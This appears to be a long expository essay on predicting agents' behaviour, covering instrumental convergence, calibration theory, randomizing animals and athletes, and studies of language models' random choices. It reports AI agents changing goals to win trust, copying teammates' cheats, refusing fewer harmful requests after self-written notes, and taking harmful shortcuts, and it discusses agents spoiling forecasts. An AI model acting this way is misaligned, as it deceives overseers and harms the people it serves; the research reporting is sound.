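An agent might keep pursuing some things after its goals change. Money, information and staying in operation are useful to a system that wants to make paperclips, and they would be just as useful if it switched to making thumbtacks. Writers on AI call this idea instrumental convergence. If the idea is correct, a predictor who knows nothing about an agent's new goals can still expect it to accept free money and resist attempts to switch it off.

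In a simple model of the argument, an agent chooses between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, while the second lets the agent choose later among 99 others. If its new goal is equally likely to rank any of the 100 outcomes highest, there is a 99% chance that it will take the second door. A predictor can therefore be confident that the agent will take the second door, even though it could then choose any of the 99 outcomes.

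This assumes that the new goal is random. An agent that picks its own goal may pick one for which the usual aims are useless. The chess program that gave itself a goal satisfied by every outcome would no longer need money or anything else. A modest goal can have a similar effect. An agent that only wants to deliver one parcel by noon has no use for a fortune, and acquiring one would delay the delivery.

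Agents that change their goals to reassure others are an even clearer exception. Miller and colleagues' AI system made itself hate breaking promises so that Alice would trust it. If Alice were more worried that it would seize money or refuse to be switched off, it could make itself dislike doing those things. A predictor who still expected it to do them would be wrong, because it had changed its goals to win Alice's trust.

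This also explains how the argument is compatible with *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, which implies that nothing follows about an agent's choices in a new environment if its real goal could be anything. Possible goals include being poor and being switched off. To expect an agent to seek money, a predictor must judge that it is unlikely to have adopted such a goal. That judgement seems reasonable for an agent whose goals have drifted by accident, or one that must compete with others to survive. It is much weaker for an agent that chooses its goals with an audience in mind.

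Even a correct forecast of this kind may leave out what matters most. An honest driver and one who plans to steal the cash will both make sure it is in the van before they set off, so the bank could predict this and still not know where the driver will take the money.

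## Forecasts from statistical regularities

A bank with only one driver has to consider that driver's goals, but a bank with thousands can budget for theft without knowing anything about them as individuals, as long as roughly the same share of them steal each year. Such forecasts rely on randomness averaging out over many decisions, which happens only if the decisions are not too strongly correlated.

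### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose three agents, Dora, Emil and Fay, each decide 10,000 times whether to cooperate with a partner. Dora makes an independent draw for every decision, with a 70% chance of cooperating. Emil picks a cooperation rate once, with every rate between 40% and 100% equally likely, then makes all his draws at that rate. Fay does the same but picks a new rate after every 100 decisions.

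A predictor who knows all this will give each of them a 70% chance of cooperating on the first decision and expect each to cooperate 7,000 times in total. But the predictor can't be equally sure of all three totals. Uncertainty is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. For a bell curve, about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. The square of the standard deviation, called the variance, is easier to calculate with because the variances of independent quantities add up.

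If a cooperative act counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, each of Dora's decisions has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Her 10,000 decisions have a total variance of 2,100, which gives a standard deviation of about 46 decisions, or 0.46 percentage points. The chance that she cooperates between 69% and 71% of the time is about 97%.

Emil's total depends almost entirely on the one rate he picks. A rate drawn evenly from a range of 60 points has a variance of 60²/12 = 300, so its standard deviation is 17.3 points. But the predictor can estimate the rate from his early decisions. If he cooperates in 85 of the first 100, the standard deviation of that estimate is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 points. After 100 decisions it is never more than 5 points, whatever his rate. The predictor can then forecast the rest of his total with about the same accuracy.

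Fay makes 100 picks like Emil's, and their average has a variance of 300/100 = 3. Chance in the individual draws adds 0.18, so her total has a standard deviation of √3.18, or about 1.8 points. But her past picks don't help predict the next rate she will pick.

| Agent | All 10,000 decisions, before the start | Next 100 decisions, after a long record |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.5 points | 4.6 points |
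| Emil | 17.3 points | at most about 5 points |
| Fay | 1.8 points | 17.8 points, before a new block |

In all three cases, the variance of the average of *n* decisions is *v*/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*c*, where *v* is the variance of a single decision and *c* is the average covariance between two decisions, which measures how far they tend to go the same way. More decisions shrink the first term but not the second. For Dora, *c* is zero, while for Emil it is 0.03, the variance of his rate, so the variance of his average never falls below 0.03. Fay's decisions go together only within a block, so her average covariance is just 0.0003.

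### When the order doesn't matter

A real predictor seldom knows whether an agent has a fixed rate, but the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that it may not need to know. A sequence of decisions is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many are cooperative, not on their order. Emil's sequence is exchangeable because he is as likely to cooperate twice and then refuse as to refuse and then cooperate twice.

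De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no decisions has the same probabilities as one produced by an agent like Emil, who picks a rate once and then makes each decision independently at that rate. A predictor who is convinced that the order of an agent's decisions doesn't matter can therefore treat that agent like Emil. The predictor starts with a range of possible rates, counts the cooperative acts, and expects the observed frequency to continue.

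Instead of picking a rate, the agent could draw from an urn that starts with seven white balls for "cooperate" and three black ones for "refuse", returning each ball with another of the same colour. The agent then forms habits, because each act makes the same act more likely next time. Yet two cooperative acts and a refusal have the same probability in any order, namely (7 × 8 × 3)/(10 × 11 × 12), or 12.7%. By de Finetti's theorem, nobody could tell from the agent's decisions whether it used the urn or had secretly picked a rate at the start.

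Fay's 10,000 decisions are not exchangeable, because the predictor can learn something about one decision from another in the same block, but not from one in a different block. Carl's coins are more obviously not exchangeable, because he is certain to show heads, tails, heads, tails and never shows heads, heads, tails, tails.

The theorem assumes an endless sequence. Suppose instead that an agent shuffles 10,000 cards, 7,000 of them marked "cooperate", and works through the pack. The order doesn't matter here either, but the total is fixed from the start, so anyone who has counted the first 9,999 cards knows the last one. Over a short stretch the difference is small, and Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) a limit on it that depends on the share of the sequence the predictor looks at. For 100 yes-or-no decisions out of 10,000, every probability is within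 four percentage points of what some agent like Emil would produce.

### Many copies and one seed

A company might instead run 10,000 copies of one program, each making one decision with a 70% chance of cooperating. If the copies draw independently, the number that cooperate is as predictable as Dora's total.

Now suppose that all the copies face the same decision and use the same pseudorandom generator with the same secret seed. They all get the same result, so either all 10,000 cooperate or none does. The cooperation rate still averages 70%, but its standard deviation is 46 points.

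A predictor who tested one copy a day, with a new seed each day, could not discover that the copies share a seed, even after years, because each copy cooperates on 70% of days whether or not the seed is shared. The predictor would have to compare two copies on the same day. A predictor who knows the seed is shared can watch one copy act and forecast what all the others will do that day.

The number of independent draws matters, not the number of copies. If the company uses 100 seeds, each for 100 copies, the standard deviation is 4.6 points, ten times what it would be if every copy had its own seed. It is also 4.6 points if only a tenth of the copies share one seed and the rest draw independently.

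The difference is greatest for rare failures. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day, 10,000 independent copies will produce about ten failures a day, and the company can employ people to deal with them. If the copies share a seed that changes daily, there will usually be no failures for months or years, and then all 10,000 will fail at once.

Copies can also act alike because they read the same message or see what the others have done. Vaid's agents were far more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so one early cheat could lead a whole team to do the same. Some agents deliberately share a random draw to help them coordinate, which makes their total just as hard to forecast.

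### An agent that spoils the forecast

None of the agents so far has reacted to the forecast, but an agent could easily and deliberately falsify one as narrow as the forecast for Dora. If a predictor says that an agent will cooperate between 69% and 71% of the time, and the agent is on course for exactly 7,000 cooperative acts, it can falsify the forecast by refusing 101 more times. Scriven observed that an agent can falsify a predicted frequency as easily as a predicted act.

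The predictor can try to keep up by issuing a new probability before each decision. It takes many decisions to show that forecasts of 70% were wrong. To measure the calibration error, the predictor groups the decisions by forecast, finds the gap in each group between the forecast and how often the predicted choice occurred, and averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

A deterministic forecasting rule turns the record so far into a single probability, without any randomness. The statistician A. P. Dawid had thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that a coherent rule of this kind could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in one page. For any such rule, an agent can work out the next forecast and act with a different probability:

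- If the forecast is 50% or less, the agent adds 50 points, so it answers a forecast of 30% by cooperating with probability 80%.
- If the forecast is above 50%, the agent subtracts it from 100%, so it answers a forecast of 70% by cooperating with probability 30%.

No forecast matches the rate of cooperation it produces. If the rule repeatedly forecasts a 70% chance of cooperation, the agent will cooperate on about 30% of those occasions, and more data will only confirm the error.

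Like the rebel Bob, an agent can do this without randomness by cooperating if the forecast is below 50% and refusing otherwise. The calibration error is then always at least 50 percentage points. Oakes's result shows that each forecasting rule has some sequence that defeats it, but an agent can produce that sequence deliberately only if it sees the forecast or has enough computing power to work it out.

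Belot proves in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that any given forecasting rule is miscalibrated on almost every sequence, in a topological sense of "almost every". His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by as many decisions as they like. One player can ruin the rule's calibration, whatever the other does, by spoiling forecasts on each turn until the average error is large enough. An agent that wanted to ruin a forecaster's record could therefore behave normally for long periods, provided that it always went back to spoiling forecasts and spoiled enough to outweigh those periods.

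"Almost every" is misleading for an agent that isn't trying to make forecasts fail. If Anna tosses a fair coin forever, the rule "always forecast 50%" will be calibrated with probability 1, even though most sequences, in Belot's sense of "most", would defeat it. His result doesn't take into account how likely an agent is to produce each sequence.

### A forecaster that randomizes

The spoiling agent succeeds because it knows the forecast before it acts. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a predictor can stay calibrated against such an agent by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Given enough decisions, the predictor can make its calibration error as small as it likes, as long as the agent has to act without seeing the forecast the predictor has chosen. This holds even if the agent knows the predictor's method, every past forecast and the probabilities behind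 the next one.

Hart's own proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem:

1. Restrict the forecasts to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and fix the number of decisions. The predictor and the agent are now playing a finite game in which the predictor wants a low calibration error and the agent a high one.
2. Suppose the predictor knew the agent's strategy, including any probabilities in it. Before each decision, it could work out the chance that the agent will cooperate and announce that chance to the nearest 10%. Rounding would put each forecast off by at most 5 points, and over enough decisions luck would add no more than about another 5.
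3. So for every strategy of the agent, the predictor has a reply that keeps the expected error to 10 points. By the minimax theorem, the predictor then has a single mixed strategy that does so against every agent, without knowing which one it faces.

The last step would normally be a fallacy. Every child has a mother, for example, but no woman is the mother of every child. The step is valid here because the game is finite and the players can randomize.

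Hart shows that *N*³ decisions are enough for an expected error of at most 1/*N*. With 10,000 decisions, the predictor can therefore guarantee an expected error of just under 5 points, about ten times the standard deviation of Dora's total. Improvements have been slow. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives only a slightly better guarantee for long sequences. With a thousand times as many decisions, the guaranteed average error falls by a factor of 10 under the 1998 result and 10.3 under the 2026 one, while the random variation in Dora's total falls by a factor of 32.

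Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method for making the forecasts, which the minimax proof doesn't provide. Suppose the predictor has said "60%" 50 times and the agent cooperated on 34 of them, four more than the forecast implied. The predictor has also said "70%" 40 times, and the agent cooperated on 26 of them, two fewer than implied. The predictor now says "60%" with probability 1/3 and "70%" with probability 2/3.

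If the agent cooperates, it makes the 60% record worse when the draw is "60%" and the 70% record better when the draw is "70%". If it refuses, it does the reverse. The predictor has weighted the draw so that these effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the agent does. An agent that saw the draw would cooperate whenever it was "60%" and refuse whenever it was "70%", and both records would keep getting worse. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) points out that the error may then never shrink. Like the guard with two gates, the predictor can publish the probabilities but has to hide the draw.

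The predictor doesn't need secrecy if it accepts a slightly looser standard that judges nearly equal forecasts, such as 49.99% and 50.01%, together. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) proves that a deterministic rule can meet this standard even against an agent that sees every forecast. Against Bob, for example, the predictor can alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%. Bob cooperates after the lower forecast and refuses after the higher one, so he cooperates half the time, which matches the grouped forecasts of about 50%.

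If the response to the forecast is smooth, such a rule's forecasts end up close to ones that stay true when people know them, like the pollster's 54%.

### What calibration is worth

The forecasts for Bob are calibrated but nearly useless. They stay at about 50%, while anyone who knows his habit and sees the forecast can predict exactly what he will do.

The Brier score, a common measure, does reward information. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two perfectly calibrated forecasters on weather that alternates between rain and sun, like Carl's coins. The one who forecasts 100% and 0% in turn scores 0, while the one who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecasts separate days that turn out differently. Since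 both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, their scores differ only because of refinement.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a forecaster who says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one. This forecaster is not calibrated, because it always rains after "90%" and never after "10%". But the forecaster's Brier score is 0.01, far better than the score of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

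The problem also arises with real data. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) tested an earlier method by Foster, which guarantees approximate calibration, on hourly rain records from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012. After about 2,000 forecasts, the method gave a 35% chance of rain every time. It rained in about 37% of the hours, so the forecasts were close to calibrated, but they did not distinguish rainy hours from dry ones.

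One remedy is to test calibration separately on parts of the record. Carl always shows heads in odd-numbered rounds, so someone who always forecasts 50% fails a check of those rounds alone. If Carl instead repeated a pattern of two heads and then two tails, the forecast would pass that check but fail one limited to rounds following two heads. Foster and Vohra report that a randomizing forecaster can satisfy any list of such checks in the long run, even one that includes every check a computer program could carry out. Such a forecaster would eventually have to notice any simple pattern in an agent's behaviour.

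A forecaster can pass these checks without understanding the agent. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that pass or fail a forecaster after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the agent can also almost always pass it by randomizing their forecasts. This may take an impractical amount of computation, and a checker can often do better by comparing two forecasters.

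The guarantee is still useful to someone who acts on the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that calibration is equivalent to having no regret, whatever the decision-maker's gains and losses, as long as these are bounded. Suppose a lender makes a loan whenever the forecast chance of repayment is at least 80%. If the forecasts are calibrated, the lender can't find in hindsight that lending every time the forecast was 60% would have been profitable.

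In matching pennies, a matcher who follows calibrated forecasts will at least roughly break even in the long run, even against an opponent who tries to spoil the forecasts, provided that the opponent can't see the random draws behind them. Tossing a fair coin gives the matcher the same guarantee. To beat the opponent, the matcher needs real knowledge of how that opponent plays.

### When frequency forecasts work

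A predictor needs many independent draws to forecast a total from a past frequency. It can partly check for independence by dividing the record into blocks and measuring how much the frequency varies between them. In blocks of 100 decisions, the cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points for Dora and 17.8 for Fay, so a few dozen blocks are enough to tell them apart. For a population of programs, the predictor can instead check whether the copies vary together from day to day.

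The frequency must also be stable, or change in a stable way. Fay's rate keeps changing, but the predictor can forecast her total because she always picks the rate from the same range. If she switched halfway through to rates between 0% and 60%, her expected total would fall from 70% to 50%, and the predictor could not foresee this from the first 5,000 decisions.

Finally, the agent must be unable or unwilling to respond to the forecast. It may be unable because it can't see the forecast or work it out, or because it is only a small part of the total. One rebel among 10,000 independent agents can change the total by no more than 0.01 points, but 500 rebels who refuse together lower the expected total by 3.5 points, more than seven times the standard deviation the predictor would otherwise expect. A rebel with many copies can therefore throw a population forecast off much further than a rebel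 acting alone.

Agents are often unwilling to change their behaviour to defeat a forecast because doing so would leave them worse off. Drivers, for example, don't crash their cars just to prove an insurer's forecast wrong. Frequencies can be steady even when agents are competing. Foster and Young noted that outsiders may see regular averages while the players keep misjudging each other's next move.

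The guard with two gates meets all these conditions. The guard makes a new draw each night, has no reason to change the probabilities while the gates keep their values, and would lose more on average to a well-informed attacker by changing them. An attacker can forecast that the guard will stand at gate A on about 7,500 of 10,000 nights, with a standard deviation of 43 nights, but gains nothing from knowing this.

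## What animals, people and AI systems manage in practice

The guard with two gates makes a new random draw every night, keeps the result secret and follows it. Real agents find each of these steps difficult, and many agents face opponents who can still react after the draw.

### Prey that move erratically

Many animals zigzag or turn abruptly when a predator chases them. Biologists call this protean behaviour, and usually explain it as a way to stop the predator from anticipating where its prey will be. Few researchers had tested this explanation. In one early experiment, people hunted moving targets on a screen and found them harder to catch when the targets' random turns covered a wide range of angles than a narrow one. But every target turned at random to some extent, so the experiment didn't compare random movement with regular movement.

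Richardson, Dickinson and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Unpredictable movement as an anti-predator strategy*. Forty students wore virtual-reality headsets and tried to keep a red dot on a black sphere that flew around them. The sphere moved in straight lines, turning at the end of each. Its speed, the distance between turns and the angle of the turns could each be low throughout, high throughout or random. Each student followed all 27 combinations for ten seconds each.

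The students' aim got only modestly worse as more of the three features became random. Spheres with no randomness, which typically flew in a spiral, could be as hard to follow as spheres with all three features random. A sphere that was always fast was harder to follow than one whose speed was random, presumably because the second was sometimes slow. Randomness was most effective in spheres that made random turns at a constant high speed. As with the cash van, randomizing helped only where it didn't mean giving up a better option.

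The students had little time to get used to any one sphere. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, gave their predators more practice. They tested 28 blue acaras, a small predatory fish, with artificial prey that a robot under the tank moved with magnets. The prey fled in a straight line when a fish came within 27 centimetres. For half the fish, it always fled at the same angle to their approach, and for the others it fled at a new random angle in each of 20 trials.

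Prey that fled at random angles did not take longer to catch. Fish that knew the angle approached faster if the prey was going to flee directly away, since that made for the longest chase. Fish that couldn't know the angle approached at a medium speed, and accelerated harder than the other fish when the prey darted off at a sharp angle. This may have used more energy, which could matter in a longer chase with many turns.

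Once the prey moved, it kept to its randomly chosen escape direction, so the fish could see where it was going and follow. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that random escapes may work better against predators that ambush their prey and can't adjust once they have struck. *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (2017), a study of desert rodents, similarly distinguishes simple chases, which the faster animal or the one with more stamina often wins, from strikes aimed at the prey's future position, which the predator has to predict.

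Even a predator of that kind can delay committing to an attack. In *Unpredictable prey motion shapes behavior across time scales*, Cadigan, Smith and colleagues (2026) trained three bats to sit on a platform and track a mealworm pulled towards them on a motorised wire. The mealworm came straight in during 304 trials, and unexpectedly reversed direction one to two metres from the bat in 557. Bats call much faster just before they seize their prey. This faster calling typically began when the mealworm was 300 millimetres away if it had come straight in, but only 75 millimetres away if it had reversed. The bats also made slightly more of their calls in quick bursts during the approach, which give more information about where the prey is. The mealworm always ended up in front of the bat, so the experiment can't show whether erratic movement would have saved it.

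There is some evidence that erratic movement can protect real prey. Richardson and colleagues describe a study of fruit flies under attack by dragonflies. The flies seldom tried to dodge, and the erratic turns they make in ordinary flight foiled more attacks than their deliberate manoeuvres did. A fly doesn't need to know that it is being hunted, or what the hunter expects, for these turns to protect it.

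### Rats against a computer

Other animals seem to work out what a predictor will forecast when they can, and choose at random when they can't. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats choose between two ports while a computer tried to predict each choice. A rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so flipping a fair coin would have earned a reward half the time.

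The weakest computer did not respond to a bias in a rat's choices until the bias passed a certain threshold. Rats earned a reward on 41.6% of trials in their first session against it, and after more practice some reached 60%. That is too far above 50% to be luck, so these rats had evidently learned something about how the computer made its predictions.

The strongest computer used a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends into one forecast. When Tervo and colleagues gave it the choices that rats had made against the weakest computer, it predicted them so well that the rats would have earned a reward on only 30.6% of trials. But rats that played against the strongest computer did about as well in their first session as rats that had faced the weakest, because their choices contained fewer patterns.

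These rats might have been choosing at random, or they might have found a cleverer way to outguess the computer. To find out, the researchers changed the task without warning so that one sequence, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. A rat that repeated it would be rewarded on a third of its choices. Rats that had previously faced a computer of medium strength discovered this within three sessions, and most of them earned a reward more than 20% of the time. Rats that had faced the strongest computer were still rewarded only 14.5% of the time, no better than random choice. They had apparently stopped attending to the results of their choices, which had protected them from a strong predictor but now made them miss an easy reward.

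Tervo and colleagues traced the switch to a brain signal carried by noradrenaline. Strengthening the signal to the anterior cingulate cortex stopped the rats from using what they had learned about the task, and weakening it led them to use that knowledge again.

Success against one predictor doesn't prove that an animal is choosing at random. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, Wang, Ortega and colleagues (2022) trained five mice to play matching pennies against the weakest of these computers, and the mice earned close to the best rewards that a random player could expect. Yet a simple model based on past rewards and habit described their choices well. The computer checked for only nine kinds of bias, so it couldn't exploit any other pattern.

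People also fall back on randomness. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (2019) reports that players of a competitive fox-and-rabbit game chose more randomly after a loss. Those who did this most were the least successful, against both simulated and human opponents. The paper still calls random choice a "safe default", because it limits how much a strong opponent can exploit a player who has no better strategy.

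### People in the laboratory

People who try to produce a random sequence usually switch too often, so a predictor who notices this can guess that the next item will differ from the last. If you toss a fair coin 20 times, there is a 77% chance of at least one run of four or more identical results, but someone making up the sequence tends to switch before a run gets that long.

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the patterns in players' moves also depend on who won the last round. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, some of which found a slight preference for rock while others did not. The most studied pattern is repeating a move that has won and changing one that has lost. In one experiment, changing the size of the reward affected how often players repeated a winning move but not how often they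 switched after a loss. A predictor could therefore rely on players' response to losing without knowing the stakes.

A predictor may not even need a record of past choices. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* describes an experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 50 people played each version of matching pennies once, against random partners. With equal prizes, about half of them chose each side. Goeree and Holt then made one player's prize for winning on one side much bigger. In theory that player should still choose each side half the time, because the opponent's prizes hadn't changed and any other split would give the opponent something to exploit. In fact 96% chose the side with the big prize, so anyone who had seen the prizes could have predicted almost all of these choices.

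### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes do much better. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, analysed 1,417 penalty kicks from European football. The ball reaches the goal in about a third of a second, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side before seeing where it is going. Most kickers have a stronger side, which for a right-footed player is usually the left. The kicks scored at these rates:

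| | Keeper goes to the kicker's weaker side | Keeper goes to the kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the stronger side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

By the same calculation as for the guard, the kicker should choose the weaker side 38.5% of the time, and the keeper should go there 42.0% of the time. Kickers actually chose it 40.0% of the time and keepers 42.3%. Averages can hide bad habits in individual players, so Palacios-Huerta also studied players with long records. Their success rates were about the same on both sides, as the theory requires, and he found no sign that a player's previous choices helped to predict the next.

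Tennis players also choose good proportions, but a pattern remains in the order of their serves. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) examined ten important matches between top professionals. They divided the points into 40 groups, according to who was serving and from which side of the court. A server who wins more often by serving left than right should serve left more, so a good mixture gives equal success on both sides. The success rates differed significantly at the 5% level in only one of the 40 groups, compared with the two expected by chance. But the players switched between left and right too often, as people do in the laboratory.

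An opponent may find this pattern hard to use. If a server changes sides 55% of the time instead of 50%, the opponent would need to see about 400 serves before the difference was twice the standard deviation expected by chance, and a player seldom serves that often in one match. A computer with a record of many matches could find the pattern more easily.

Ten matches are also too few to reveal small departures from the best proportions. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's success rates fitted the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less closely. The fit was generally better for higher-ranked players.

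Athletes may not be able to apply this skill elsewhere. For *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) tested professional footballers, poker players and bridge players in the laboratory and found little sign that professional experience helped them mix their choices well in unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta had earlier reported the opposite for footballers, so the question is unsettled. Either way, a striker can learn to choose good probabilities through years of practice without being able to produce a random sequence on request.

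### Language models asked to choose at random

Language models are bad at simulating coin tosses, even though the software that runs them picks each word by a random draw. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word, and it does poorly at turning an instruction such as "choose each side half the time" into the right probabilities.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task much like the guard's. In 1,024 separate requests, they told a model to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit its choices. An attacker who knew the model's habits would target the server it inspected least. This attack succeeds 75% of the time against a properly random guard. It would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against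 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last two models each left one server almost entirely uninspected, so they protected the system hardly better than a guard who always inspects the same server.

The models could describe the best policy, which was to choose evenly, but they didn't follow it. When they had to pick numbers, they favoured a few, such as 7 and 42, which are probably common in their training text. Their choices also depended on the order of the options. When the list was left, right, up, down and fire, they favoured "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, they favoured "left" and "right".

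Some of this bias seems to come from the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Gu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two versions of the small model OLMo 3 gave to the digits 0 to 9. The raw version gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, while the version with further training gave 69% to the digit 3. Developers can make a model's word choices more random by raising a setting called temperature, but even very high temperatures didn't make the numbers match the intended probabilities, and they caused many unusable answers.

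Many models have this problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. One of these was a coin that lands one way 70% of the time, like Ben's. When asked for one number at a time in 1,000 separate requests, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When asked for all 1,000 numbers in one answer, the best model passed 40% of the tests and the median model passed only 7%.

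A model can do better within a single answer because it has access to its earlier choices and can balance them. Gu and colleagues found that showing a model all its previous digits made the overall frequencies fairly accurate. But the model then tended to avoid the digits it had just chosen, much as tennis players switch sides too often. A predictor could therefore gain an advantage by looking at the order of the digits, even though their counts would look right.

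A model may also behave differently depending on the language of the request. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 spread its choices fairly evenly over the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when the request was in English, but did not vary its choice when the request was in Chinese. Several models produced nearly fair coin tosses in one language and heavily biased ones in the other.

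### Better methods for language models

The simplest remedy is to let the model use a real random generator. Zhao and colleagues note that people who need reliable random numbers usually have the model write a short program that calls one. Gu and colleagues found that powerful models can also convert a random number they are given into a choice with the right probabilities. So an AI agent with the right tool can carry out a mixed strategy almost perfectly. These tests measured what a model does without help, so they don't show how often a model with such a tool would use it. An agent that could use a generator but tries to choose randomly without one will still be predictable.

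Researchers have also found ways for a model to make better random choices without a tool. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) adapts rejection sampling, a classical method in which the model decides whether to accept a proposed result. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model first writes a string of random-looking characters and then applies a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. With four options, for instance, it could give each character a number, add the numbers and use the remainder after dividing by four. The string contains many small draws, so the result depends much less on the model's preference for any one answer. Capable models came close to the intended probabilities, and they did better when they reasoned longer.

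The characters in such a string may still be biased. To get a fair result from a bent coin like Ben's, von Neumann proposed tossing it twice, counting heads-then-tails as one result and tails-then-heads as the other, and starting again if the tosses match. The two results are equally likely however bent the coin is. With Ben's coin, each has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%.

In a related method from *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes two strings and compares them one position at a time. The results form a binary number, which the model converts into a fraction between 0 and 1 and then into a choice. If both strings have the same bias, the comparison should cancel most of it. Some may remain, because the model writes the second string with the first already in its context. This method came closest to the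 intended distribution in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. It requires several steps of exact arithmetic, which weaker models often get wrong.

All these methods improve the probabilities, but they don't keep the draw secret. An opponent who can read the model's reasoning can also read the string and work out the choice before the model acts.

### Variation that nobody asked for

Language models asked for a coin toss vary their answers too little, but they often give different answers when users want the same one every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built these from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right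 on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

An agent with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time, so even a small error rate can produce a drop like this. Real errors are probably more concentrated, with a model getting some questions right nearly always and others only sometimes. A forecaster can use the single-try score to predict how many questions a model will get right in total, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can be relied on for a particular question.

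*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studied what kind of errors models make. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 14, while another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. The average squared error is 16 for both. The first model's error is all bias because its answer is always 4 too high, while the second's is all variance because its answers vary but average 10. The paper defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

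The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Making a model larger reduced incoherence in some experiments and increased it in others, so greater ability alone seems unlikely to remove it. This partly qualifies Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models are easier to forecast, because they tested closely related questions and decisions rather than long tasks. According to the paper, the failures of future AI systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But incoherence in this sense describes only a model's errors, so a model that seldom fails can be highly incoherent and still be easy to predict.

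### AI agents that change as they work

Some AI agents now alter parts of themselves as they work, by saving notes on past tasks, writing new tools or training on their own output. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects of such changes. One agent, based on the programming model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of software problems three times and summarized the successful strategies. When given requests for harmful code, it refused 99.4% without the summaries and 54.4% with them, although the model's weights were the same. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

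In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models made-up records of past customer service, sales, medical and financial cases. The records suggested that a shortcut, such as giving refunds nobody had asked for, had earned good feedback. The best models often took the shortcut even when it harmed the people they were supposed to serve. But the researchers used only 40 cases and wrote the records by hand, so the results don't show how often an agent would acquire such a habit in ordinary use. Both experiments measured how safe the agents were, not how hard they were to predict. Someone could have predicted the fall in refusals by testing the agent with its notes, but not by testing it only at the start.

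Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a programming tool for mathematics, then gave it a growing record of easy problems over several rounds. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, but the model lost 0.7 points for using the tool and only 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer therefore netted 0.5 points with the tool and 1.0 without it. After five rounds, the model's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them from 59.2% to 45.2%.

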